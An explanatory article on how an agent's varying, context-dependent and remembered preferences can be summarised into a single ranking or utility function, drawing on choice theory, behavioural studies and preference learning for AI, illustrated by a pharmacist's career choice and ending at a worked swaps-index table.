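# Representing an agent's stable values from varying or remembered preferences

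## What are preferences and values, and why would anyone summarise preferences?

A preference is an agent's attitude of favouring one option over another, where an agent is a person or anything else that chooses. Most people's preferences vary with the occasion, and a friend, survey office or computer program that keeps track of them has only a partial record. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) have developed methods for condensing such a record into a representative preference, which is a single ranking or a single set of numbers. They disagree about whether the result is what the agent values, a useful description of how the agent chooses, or something the summariser has made.

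Suppose Ruth is a hospital pharmacist with two children. At 28 she took every extra shift and told her friends that work came first. At 41 she usually says that family does, but her answer still varies. After a good week she wants to run the department, which would mean longer hours, but after a bad one she wants to go part-time. Her answer also depends on how the question is worded. When her manager asks whether she would give up evenings with her children for a promotion, she says no. When her sister asks whether she would turn down a promotion to keep her evenings free, she also says no, although both questions describe the same choice. Now suppose the job of running the department opens while Ruth is travelling and out of reach. The deadline is tonight, and her sister has to answer for her. What should her sister conclude that Ruth wants?

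### Rankings and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it concerns two things. "Ruth favours her present job over going part-time" states a preference, but "Ruth likes her job" does not. An agent who finds two options equally good is indifferent between them. The usual notation is A ≻ B for "favours A over B", A ∼ B for indifference, and A ≽ B for "finds A at least as good as B".

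Preferences between pairs form a ranking, an order from best to worst with ties allowed, only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. People's preferences can be incomplete for different reasons, and a blank in the record doesn't show which reason applies. Ruth may never have thought about a research post in another city, in which case an hour's reflection would settle the matter. Or she may face two options whose advantages she cannot compare, however long she reflects.

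Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It can fail when a different feature decides each comparison. Ruth might prefer the department post to her present one for the pay, her present post to the part-time one for the colleagues, and the part-time post to the department one for the hours. Her preferences then form a circle, and no option ranks highest. The best-known argument that such circles are irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She trades A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument works only if she stays willing to pay for each swap regardless of the swaps she has already made, and not everyone accepts that she would.

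A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. An agent has one only if her preferences are complete and transitive. When only the order of the numbers matters, the information is ordinal. For Ruth's three posts, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 then represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

Cardinal information also gives how far apart the options are. The usual way to get it is through gambles, an approach that the philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Suppose that Ruth, on a given day, ranks the department post first and the part-time post last. Give the department post the number 1 and the part-time post 0. Then look for the probability p at which she is indifferent between keeping her present post for certain and a lottery that brings the department post with probability p and the part-time post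 otherwise. The expected utility of the lottery is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the present post gets the number p. At p = 0.9 it is nearly as good to her as the best of the three, and at p = 0.2 it is barely better than the worst, though the order is the same either way. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius, so one can compare differences on this scale but not ratios.

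These numbers represent preferences, not amounts of pleasure. Earlier economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, and thought that preferences followed from it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure this quantity. Economists then began to treat preference as basic and utility as only a number that represents it.

### Noise, context and lasting change

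Some of the variation in Ruth's answers is noise, meaning it has no systematic cause. If her sister asks her the same question twice in the same setting, Ruth may answer differently because she misread it, lost interest, or found the choice close. Asking more often helps, because errors in one direction tend to offset errors in the other.

Asking more often does not help when preferences depend on context. Context here means any feature of the occasion (wording, mood, time, task) that affects a choice but is assumed not to affect the worth of the options. The manager could ask about evenings every month for a year and get the same no each time, and the manager's record would still conflict with the sister's.

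The economists Bernheim and Rangel formalise the idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect behaviour but that a planner choosing on the person's behalf would ignore. Their examples include when the person chooses, how the options are presented, and which option is labelled the "status quo". A choice reversal occurs when a person chooses differently from the same X under two different ancillary conditions.

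Deciding which features belong to an option and which belong to the setting takes judgement. If the description of an option included every feature of the occasion, no option would ever recur, and we could learn nothing from past choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car would still be red if a planner picked it, so colour is part of the option, but it would no longer be "chosen by Ruth on a Friday", so that description is part of the setting.

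Mood is hard to classify. Bernheim and Rangel class hunger and passing moods with the things that bear on welfare, and for many choices this is clearly right, since a meal does more for someone who is hungry. But the post would last for years, much longer than Ruth's mood in her bad week, so her sister has good reason to treat the mood as context.

Ruth changed between the ages of 28 and 41 and did not change back. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research on such shifts across the life span, from adolescents' strong response to rewards and peers to the growing weight of close relationships in later life. A lasting change in preferences may leave what a person cares about unchanged. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop favouring fluoride toothpaste while caring about her teeth as much as before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan,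 Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes harder cases, in which a person's preferences drift, she changes them deliberately, or an experience transforms her. The later preferences in these cases need not rest on better information than the earlier ones, so "go with the better-informed answer" is no use as a rule.

A single changed answer is not enough to tell whether the cause is noise, context or a lasting change, and each calls for a different remedy. If the cause is noise, averaging the answers is suitable. If the answer depends on context, someone has to decide which settings to trust. If the change is lasting, the old answers may be irrelevant. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They argue that whether an AI system should follow the earlier judgement, the later one or some mixture depends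 on why the judgement changed.

### Prediction, welfare and values

How Ruth's sister should use the record also depends on her purpose. She may only want to guess what Ruth would have replied. She may want to promote Ruth's welfare, meaning how well Ruth's life goes. Or she may want an answer that fits Ruth's values, the things that matter to Ruth in a lasting way. Kanwal and Tran treat values as the most abstract of four layers of preference, above passing wants, practical goals and identity. Other writers deny that values are preferences.

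Economists have often used one ranking for all of these purposes. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to a theory in which a single ordering reflects a person's interests, represents his welfare, sums up his idea of what should be done and describes what he actually does. He concluded that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

The gap between predicting someone's choices and promoting their welfare is the easiest to see. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as the person's actual interests. It lists five circumstances that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time.

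Suppose Ruth's hospital leaves staff out of its pension scheme unless they fill in a form, and she never gets round to it. She will probably still be outside the scheme next year, but that is poor evidence that she is better off without a pension, because the same inertia would have kept her in if the hospital had enrolled everyone who did not object. Anyone who wants to predict Ruth's behaviour has to include this inertia in the model, whereas someone looking after her interests has to correct for it.

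People can also choose against their own welfare without making a mistake. Ruth may take the department post because the patients need a competent head, knowing that it will make her own life harder. This choice fits her values even though it goes against her welfare. People consider others, justice and their commitments when they choose, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, it does not seem possible to tie preferences strongly to both welfare and choice.

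Even an accurate record of what people would enjoy can leave out their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey that asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers are enough to learn what would please them, but learning what they think is right, including legal and moral considerations, would require a different question.

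Bernheim and Rangel adopt a reading of welfare economics in which choices are a proper guide to welfare simply because they are choices, so there is no need to look for true objectives behind them. They also argue that a model that predicts choices well cannot settle questions of welfare. A utility function fitted to choices is useful for forecasting, but it only restates those choices, so it cannot show which of them to honour when they conflict.

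### Who needs a summary, and who did without one

Welfare economists need a summary of a person's preferences, or some substitute for one, because they have to say whether a policy makes people better off. Suppose a person picks y over x the day before consumption, but x over y at the moment of consumption. One economist may trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation. Another may trust the later one, believing that people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that patterns of choice alone cannot resolve the dispute, and their method leaves such pairs unranked.

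People who decide for others often have to rank the two options. A relative or trustee has to act on one view of what the person wants. Ruth's sister, for example, has a form with a box for yes and a box for no.

Designers of AI systems need something a machine can work with. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, the designers fit a reward function (a utility function in all but name) to the comparisons, and they then train the system to score well on it. A complete list of a person's comparisons would be enormous, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, and would offer little help in a situation not on the list. A reward function is compact and extends to new cases. To fit one, designers usually assume that people choose by a rule of this kind:

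P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of choosing c grows with its expected utility. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases the person becomes more likely to pick the best option. With β = 1 and two options one unit of utility apart, the person picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

The rule allows for noise, but a designer who fits one fixed U to all of Ruth's answers must also treat the effects of her moods, her manager's wording and the thirteen years between ages 28 and 41 as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the assumption of fixed preferences for brief interactions on a narrow task, but reject it for an assistant that serves someone over a long period. Kanwal and Tran add that such an assistant will itself help shape what its user comes to want.

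Economists working in standard choice theory never needed a method for reconciling conflicting preferences, because they assumed that preferences did not conflict. As Bernheim and Rangel observe in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, they start from the premise that choice does not vary with ancillary conditions. They also assume a consistency requirement called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If Ruth picks X from a set that also contains Y, then she picks Y from another set containing both only if she is equally willing to pick X. An agent who meets this requirement for every set of options has one complete and transitive ranking, which an observer can infer from her choices between pairs of options.

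A further assumption is that preferences stay stable over the years. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) is the classic defence of this assumption. It proposes to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker admit that the thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. One of their cases is a listener who wants more good music the more of it she hears. They argue that her tastes have stayed the same but she has built up skill, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to. She consumes more appreciation, on their account, because it now takes her less time.

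According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change after that paper. The encyclopedia gives several reasons for thinking they stopped too soon, one of which is that self-restraint is hard to make sense of unless a person's motives can really change. Stigler and Becker's approach could well explain why Ruth wanted long shifts at 28 and short ones at 41. With two children, she gives up more for each hour at work, so her preference could have changed even if her tastes had not. Her different answers to her manager and her sister are harder to explain this way, because no price or income changed between the two wordings.

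## How much do a person's preferences vary, and what does memory keep of them?

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people also changed their answers without any change in prices or income. The study measured how often someone answers the same moral question differently within a week or so.

Participants imagined that only one kidney was available and chose which of two patients should get it. Each patient's description gave eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, the years already spent on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Most were random, but the same six pairs appeared twice in every session, so a person who attended all five sessions saw each of them ten times. To keep people from remembering the pairs, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient stood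 on the left. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average.

The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who drop out or fail attention checks may well have less stable preferences than those who stay, so the figures could understate how much the whole group varied.

The six repeated pairs differ in difficulty. In one of the easy pairs, Keswani and colleagues gave patient A more years of life to gain (15 against 10) and patient B the advantage on the other seven features. In one of the hard pairs, each patient has the advantage on four features. Patient A has waited longer, could work more hours after a transplant, has a healthier weight and has committed no violent crimes (patient B has committed two). Patient B has more dependent children, would gain more years of life, drinks less and is less likely to reject the kidney.

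For each person i and each repeated pair S, the researchers computed a "response stability":

RS(S; i) = (times i gave their more common answer to S) ÷ (times i saw S)

The score lies between 0.5 and 1. Someone who picks patient B in eight showings out of ten scores 0.8, which means they give their less common answer 20 per cent of the time. Someone who decides by tossing a coin would score about 0.62 on average over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

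The average rate of changed answers ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent across pairs and was lowest for the easy ones. Choosing at random would give about 38 per cent, so on the pairs with the most changes, people were roughly halfway between complete consistency and chance.

Answers were less stable when the person found the pair hard, took many features into account, or took longer to decide. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had already linked instability to difficulty and response time in a group of fewer than 50 people. These links do not show that the instability is more than random noise, although Keswani and colleagues take them to. They count a pair as difficult if the two patients score nearly the same on a rule fitted to the person's other answers, and random error is more likely to change the choice when the scores are close. Random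 utility models, in which each option's utility varies around a fixed average, predict the same pattern.

Models of how people decided provide better evidence of real change. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model, which turns the differences between two patients into a probability of choosing one of them. They then used the models from different sessions to predict choices in 10,000 random pairs and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. The more time there was between two sessions, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so two models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed. But that imprecision should be no greater after eight days than after two, so the decline in agreement over time suggests some real drift.

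### Which answer should count?

Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on both measures to find out what was changing. For 147 people, answers and fitted models were both steadier than the median, and for 153 both were less steady. The remaining 104 were steadier than the median on only one measure.

People with steady answers tended to use few features from the start, and over the sessions they relied increasingly on the one they considered most important. Among people with unsteady answers, some kept using many features with similar weights, while others changed the weights from session to session. The researchers report that these changes in weights grew strongly over time, but their measure is a running total of squared changes, so it cannot fall. Only the comparison between groups is informative, and it shows larger shifts in the people who were unsteady on both measures.

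These differences affect how well a person's choices can be predicted. The researchers trained small neural networks on 80 per cent of a person's answers and tested them on the rest. With one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. The gap was only 5 points with GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everybody's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group worse than the personal networks did. When they trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unsteady group became more frequent over time in three cases out of four. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer to a pair one time in five, a program that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong that often.

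If the choice between the earlier answer, the later one and an average depends on why the answer changed, the data of Keswani and colleagues show how hard that choice is. Someone who considers eight features in the first session and two in the last may have grown tired, which would make the earlier answers the better guide, or may have worked out what they think matters, which would favor the later ones. An average might describe a rule the person never used. Someone who keeps considering many features may still be undecided, or may believe that every case deserves a fresh look. Choices alone do not distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers conclude that one has to collect people's reasons as well.

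People's accounts of their reasons can also be unreliable. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. Keswani and colleagues found that these scores differed most from the fitted weights among the people with the steadiest answers, who claimed to use more features than their choices showed. The difference was only just significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who choose consistently know how they choose.

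The study has limits that bear on Ruth's case. The patients were hypothetical, the participants were not doctors, and the sessions spanned days, while Ruth's sister has to deal with a change over thirteen years.

### The same problem in two wordings

The kidney pairs were worded the same way each time, but Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, varied the wording of a single problem. They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent of the students chose Programme A.

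A second group of 155 students read a description of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome, and 78 per cent took the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by the starting point from which people measure an outcome. If people start from everyone dying, 200 survivors are a gain, and each further life saved feels like a slightly smaller gain than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. If they start from everyone living, 400 deaths are a loss, and each further death adds less to that loss. The certain death of 400 people then seems worse than a two-thirds chance that 600 die.

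Each student saw only one wording, so we can only infer how many would reverse their choice. If the two groups were alike, 72 per cent of such students would choose the certain outcome on reading the first wording, and 78 per cent would choose the gamble on reading the second. These add up to 150 per cent, so at least half the students would do both. The shift was smaller in a much larger survey across 42 countries, which also assigned each person to one wording. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports that 66 per cent chose the certain outcome when the text described lives saved and 37 per cent when it described deaths.

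LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave both wordings to the same 292 Princeton undergraduates about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Of these participants, 72 per cent made the same choice both times. About 21 per cent switched in the direction expected from the wording and 7 per cent switched the opposite way, a net shift of 14 points.

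The effect of the wording is larger when we compare only the students' first answers. Only 25 per cent of those who first read about lives saved took the gamble, against 57 per cent of those who first read about deaths. That 32-point gap is more than twice the net shift between first and second answers, so many students must have stuck to a first answer that the wording had already swayed. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking were more consistent than the others (79 per cent against 65), but the wording swayed their first answers just as much. Anyone who saw only their two matching choices would have inferred a stable preference, but some of them might have made the opposite choice both times if they had read the versions in the other order.

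One objection is that the two wordings do not mean the same thing to every reader. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which the usual shift appeared among people who took "200" to mean "at least 200", but not among those who took it to mean exactly 200. At least 200 survivors is better than at least 400 deaths, so people who read the text this way and switch are not contradicting themselves. Ruth may also understand her two questions differently. When her manager asks whether she would give up her evenings, she may hear "all of them, for good", while her sister's question about keeping them free may seem to be about most evenings. Before the sister attributes the different answers to wording, she should check that Ruth took both questions to be about the same job.

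### Are preferences stored or built when someone asks?

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people form preferences by retrieving past reactions, attitudes and episodes that seem relevant. Preferences therefore behave like other memories, in that they partly carry over from one occasion to the next but can also change. This position lies between two others. One treats a preference as a fixed entry in memory, which a change of wording should not alter. The other holds that people have no preference about most things until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the occasion supplies.

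Their account of the retrieval, known as query theory, has four steps:

1. The person breaks the decision down into simpler questions, such as "what is good about this option?" and "what is bad about it?", usually without being aware of it.
2. The person takes these questions one after the other, and the task suggests the order. Someone who has to pick one of three CDs thinks first of what is good about each, and someone who has to reject one thinks first of what is bad. A homeowner naming a selling price starts with the good features of the house, while a buyer may start with its faults.
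3. The answers to the first question temporarily suppress the answers to the next. Weber and Johnson compare this to trying to recall a new telephone number just after someone has read out the old one.
4. The person prefers the option with the better balance of retrieved reasons. Since the first question yields more reasons than it would have done in second place, the order affects the preference.

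This would explain why Ruth says no to both her manager and her sister. The manager's question frames her evenings as something she has and might give up, so she first thinks of reasons for keeping them. When she then considers the promotion, she can think of fewer reasons for it. Her sister's question frames the promotion as the thing to give up, so the order is reversed.

Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on impatience in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*. People generally want compensation for waiting, but they ask for more to delay a reward than they will give up to get a later reward sooner. To use invented figures, a person with a $50 gift certificate they can use today might ask for $20 extra to wait three months. If the certificate instead started in three months, the same person might give up only $10 to use it today, even though the delay is the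 same.

In the first experiment, participants listed their thoughts as they decided about a gift certificate. People facing a delay thought first of reasons for having it now, and people offered a speed-up thought first of reasons for waiting. The number of impatient thoughts, and how early they came, predicted how impatient the choice was. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants in which order to list their reasons. The difference between delaying and speeding up appeared again when participants followed the order people had used spontaneously, but disappeared when they followed the reverse order. A third experiment, which tested memory indirectly, supported the idea that the first set of reasons had interfered with the second. Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, later got the same result for losses as well as gains.

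The second experiment is the strongest evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the reasons. It shows that this order can create or remove a preference. It is weaker evidence that people silently go through the same sequence when they are not listing anything. The theory depends on the thought lists from the first experiment to support that claim.

Other findings suggest that memory keeps more than separate reasons and episodes. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, participants saw a sequence of values, recalled as many as they could and gave an overall evaluation. The values they recalled predicted the evaluation only when they did the recall task immediately before it. For the group as a whole, the plain average of all the values shown was a better predictor than the recalled values. People seem able to keep an overall impression after forgetting the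 items it was based on.

Jarecki and Rieskamp (2022), in *Comparing attribute-based and memory-based preferential choice*, tested a model in which people judge a new option by its likeness to old ones. If v(e) is how good a remembered option e was, and s(i, e) is how similar the new option i is to it, the value of the new option is

v(i) = Σ v(e) · s(i, e) ÷ Σ s(i, e)

with both sums running over all the remembered options. Suppose Ruth remembers one job that she rates 8 and another that she rates 3, and the new post has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Its value to her is (8 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 6.75. In one experiment, participants put prices on eight pens and then chose between money and a mixture of those pens and new ones. For most people, the model matched their choices better than a weighted sum of the pen's features did. The two experiments had only 32 and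 28 participants, and pens are not careers. If the model does hold more widely, two people can disagree about a new option simply because they have tried different things before, and a list of how much each feature matters to them would miss the reason.

### What memory keeps of an experience

Ruth's preferences among jobs depend partly on what her past jobs were like, or at least on what she remembers of them. Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, the pleasure or pain felt at each moment, from remembered utility, the person's later judgment of the whole experience. "Utility" here has its older sense of an amount of pleasure.

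In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found that extra pain does not always make people judge an episode as worse. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. The researchers then asked the students which trial they would rather repeat.

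The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose to repeat it. During both trials the students had turned a dial to show their discomfort. Of the 21 whose discomfort dropped clearly in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants preferred the long trial.

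Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a rule they had seen in earlier studies: people later judge an experience by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and its duration hardly counts. In one of those studies, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. The series 2, 5, 8, 4 has a higher total than 2, 5, 8 (19 versus 15), but its worst and last ratings have a lower average (6 versus 8), and people judged it much less unpleasant. In another study, patients rated their discomfort during colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes. The length had no significant effect on how bad they later said the procedure had been.

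Most students in the cold-water experiment could say which trial was longer, but they did not use this information when they chose. This makes their choice harder to explain by poor memory. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They think the students would have taken a dry towel if offered one after 60 seconds at 14 °C. Caring about how an experience ends could be a reasonable ground for the choice, but the students did not give that reason, and the researchers believe they just disliked one memory less than the other.

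A record of what someone says about past experiences is therefore a record of their judgments of those experiences. If Ruth's last month in a miserable job was pleasant, she may sincerely tell her sister that the job was not so bad. That judgment is a better guide to whether she would take such a job again than how she felt during her months there, since the students chose the trial that they remembered as easier. But how she felt during those months surely matters to her welfare too.

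### How a consistent record can come about

An arbitrary first answer can influence later ones. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which students said whether they would sell a gamble for more or less than a price taken from the last four digits of their own Social Security number. The digits influenced the price the students then asked for the gamble, though the students denied this. According to *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, similar numbers have shifted what people will pay for wine and computer accessories, and to avoid an annoying sound.

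The economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for when a person's first valuation is arbitrary and later ones are consistent with it. Suppose one shopper thinks of a low number and then offers $10 for an ordinary bottle of wine, while another thinks of a high number and offers $25. For a better bottle, the first offers $14 and the second $35. Each shopper's offers are consistent, so an observer who saw only one shopper's record couldn't tell that the prices began with an irrelevant number. Both shoppers rank the bottles the same way, so the ranking isn't arbitrary, but how much wine is worth to them compared with other things they could buy is.

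It is unclear how far the effect of irrelevant numbers extends. Weber and Johnson write that it survives experience, market feedback and payment for accuracy. But *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* states the opposite in its title, and *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction* describes the results for pleasant and unpleasant experiences as inconsistent. Irrelevant numbers probably affect what people say they would pay more than what they actually pay. Ruth's sister mostly remembers answers to questions about what Ruth would do, and these are probably the more affected kind of evidence.

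Choosing can also change a preference when no irrelevant number is involved. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* proposes that people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices, coming to like the features of the chosen option more and those of the rejected option less. This makes the same choice more likely next time. In a simulation, this process alone produced strong preferences, even though the simulated chooser received no feedback on whether its choices were good. *When Flexibility Is Stable* discusses such shifts in preferences among smells, including cases in which people did not explicitly remember the first choice. In its own experiments, people's choices were much the same a week later, but they already found the smells they chose more pleasant, so this consistency may owe little to the act of choosing.

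Merely asking people about a preference may change it. Weber and Johnson cite research in which people who had answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one in the following months. A friend who asks Ruth every few weeks whether she still wants to run the department may therefore be influencing her preference as well as tracking it.

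A more favourable explanation of consistency is that people learn what they want. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct preferences when a field is new to them and have more stable ones once they know it. For example, a first-time parent buying a pushchair does not know whether a heavy one is sturdy or just heavy, but knows quite well after pushing one around for two years.

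Hoeffler and Ariely studied this with annoying noises, which nobody had experience of. The noises varied in loudness and length, and the more annoying ones generally earned more points, which were worth money. At the start, some of the 84 participants only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, some made easy choices in which one noise was plainly the better deal, and some made hard choices with trade-offs. Everyone then chose between 45 pairs of noises and finally rated them all. A choice counted as a violation if the person later gave the chosen noise a lower rating than the rejected one.

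Violations became less frequent over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had begun with hard choices, whose members had apparently done their learning already. This interpretation needs some caution because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of violations. Also, the ratings came last, so the later choices were closer to them in time, and violations would have fallen even if people's preferences had kept drifting at a steady pace. But drift alone would not explain why the hard-choice group showed no clear fall, which is the best reason to think that facing trade-offs settles preferences.

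The same experiment suggests that confidence can be a poor guide to how stable a preference is. People who began with easy choices were the most certain of their preferences and people who began with hard ones were the least certain, although Hoeffler and Ariely judge the hard-choice group's preferences to be the more stable. If Ruth says she is absolutely sure of a preference, her sister should ask whether she has ever had to give anything up for it.

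Learning and repetition can leave identical records. Ruth may say that family comes first because years of hard choices have taught her so, or because she has said it before. In the second case she need not be insincere, and by holding to the answer she may even have made it true. But her repeated answers are then weaker evidence than they look, and one can work out by how much. Suppose each of n answers contains some error, equally large on average, and the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ. For the purpose of averaging out the errors, the n answers are worth only

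n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, twelve answers are worth twelve. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 1.8, and no number of further repetitions would bring the total to more than 2. Keswani and colleagues shuffled their kidney pairs to guard against this problem. Ruth's sister cannot shuffle anything, but she can look for occasions on which Ruth had a reason to think afresh, such as a question in unfamiliar words or a job offer that would really have cost her something. One such answer may be worth more than another ten of the usual kind.

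## Which single ranking best fits an inconsistent record of choices?

Suppose Ruth's sister has worked out that Ruth's answers depend on which of three equally common moods she is in. Call the department post x, her present post y and the part-time post z. After a good week, Ruth ranks them x, y, z. After an ordinary week, she ranks them y, z, x, because she likes her job and would rather cut her hours than increase them. After a bad week, she ranks them z, x, y, because she wants to go part-time or, if she can't, to be in charge.

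Each of these rankings is transitive, but majority voting among them produces a cycle. Ruth prefers x to y after good and bad weeks, y to z after good and ordinary weeks, and z to x after ordinary and bad weeks. Whichever post her sister picks, Ruth prefers another one to it two-thirds of the time.

Other ways of voting run into trouble too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved an impossibility theorem about combining the rankings of several voters, and it applies equally to the moods of one person. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

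- The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the moods are.
- If every mood favours one option over another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how the moods rank those two.
- No single mood decides the result in every case.

Some ways around the theorem are easier to accept for a person than for a society. Letting one voter decide everything is dictatorship, but Ruth's sister could reasonably let Ruth's mood after a good week decide the ranking if she had reason to think Ruth judges best when rested. Ruth's rankings may also vary less from mood to mood than the theorem allows. If she never ranked her present post last, for example, the three posts could not form a majority circle. Information about how strongly Ruth feels may also help, because the theorem deals only with the order of options.

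The sister may have a list of Ruth's choices without knowing which mood lay behind each. If the list is circular, Ruth's preferences may be circular too, or they may be transitive on every occasion but change between occasions. May (1954) argued from experiments and theory, in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, that people's preferences are often so far from transitive that no utility function fits them even approximately. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the second possibility with an imaginary adviser who always meets her student at whichever place is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

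There is a limit to how strong such a circle can be. In any mood in which Ruth favours x over y and y over z, she also favours x over z, so

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Ruth's moods give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each step of the circle held 70 per cent of the time, the sum would be 1.1, and no mixture of transitive moods could explain it. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this inequality on many sets of human and animal choices and found violations about as rarely as chance would produce them. A circular record is therefore much better evidence that someone's preferences vary than that they are circular at any one time.

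### The ranking with the fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose to look for the ranking that comes closest to the record. Take any candidate ranking R and go through the person's choices one by one. For each choice, count the available options that R places above the one the person picked. These are the options that would have to swap places with it before R could explain the choice. Then weight each count by how common the choice is, and add up:

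cost(R) = Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that R places above a)

Here A is a menu (the set of options on offer), a is the option the person picked from it, and f(A, a) is the share of the record in which the person picked a from A. The ranking that gives the formula its lowest value is the "swaps preference", and that value is the "swaps index", which measures how inconsistent the record is. An index of zero means one ranking explains every choice.

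One of their examples works well for Ruth. Suppose her sister remembers 100 answers. In 45 of them Ruth took x from {x, y}, and in another 45 she took y from {y, z}. In five she took y from the full menu {x, y, z}, and in the last five she took z from {x, z}. The six possible rankings cost:

| Ranking | x from {x, y} | y from {y, z} | y from {x, y, z} | z from {x, z} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
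| x, y, z | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.10** |
| y, z, x | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| y, x, z | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| z, x, y | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| z, y, x | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

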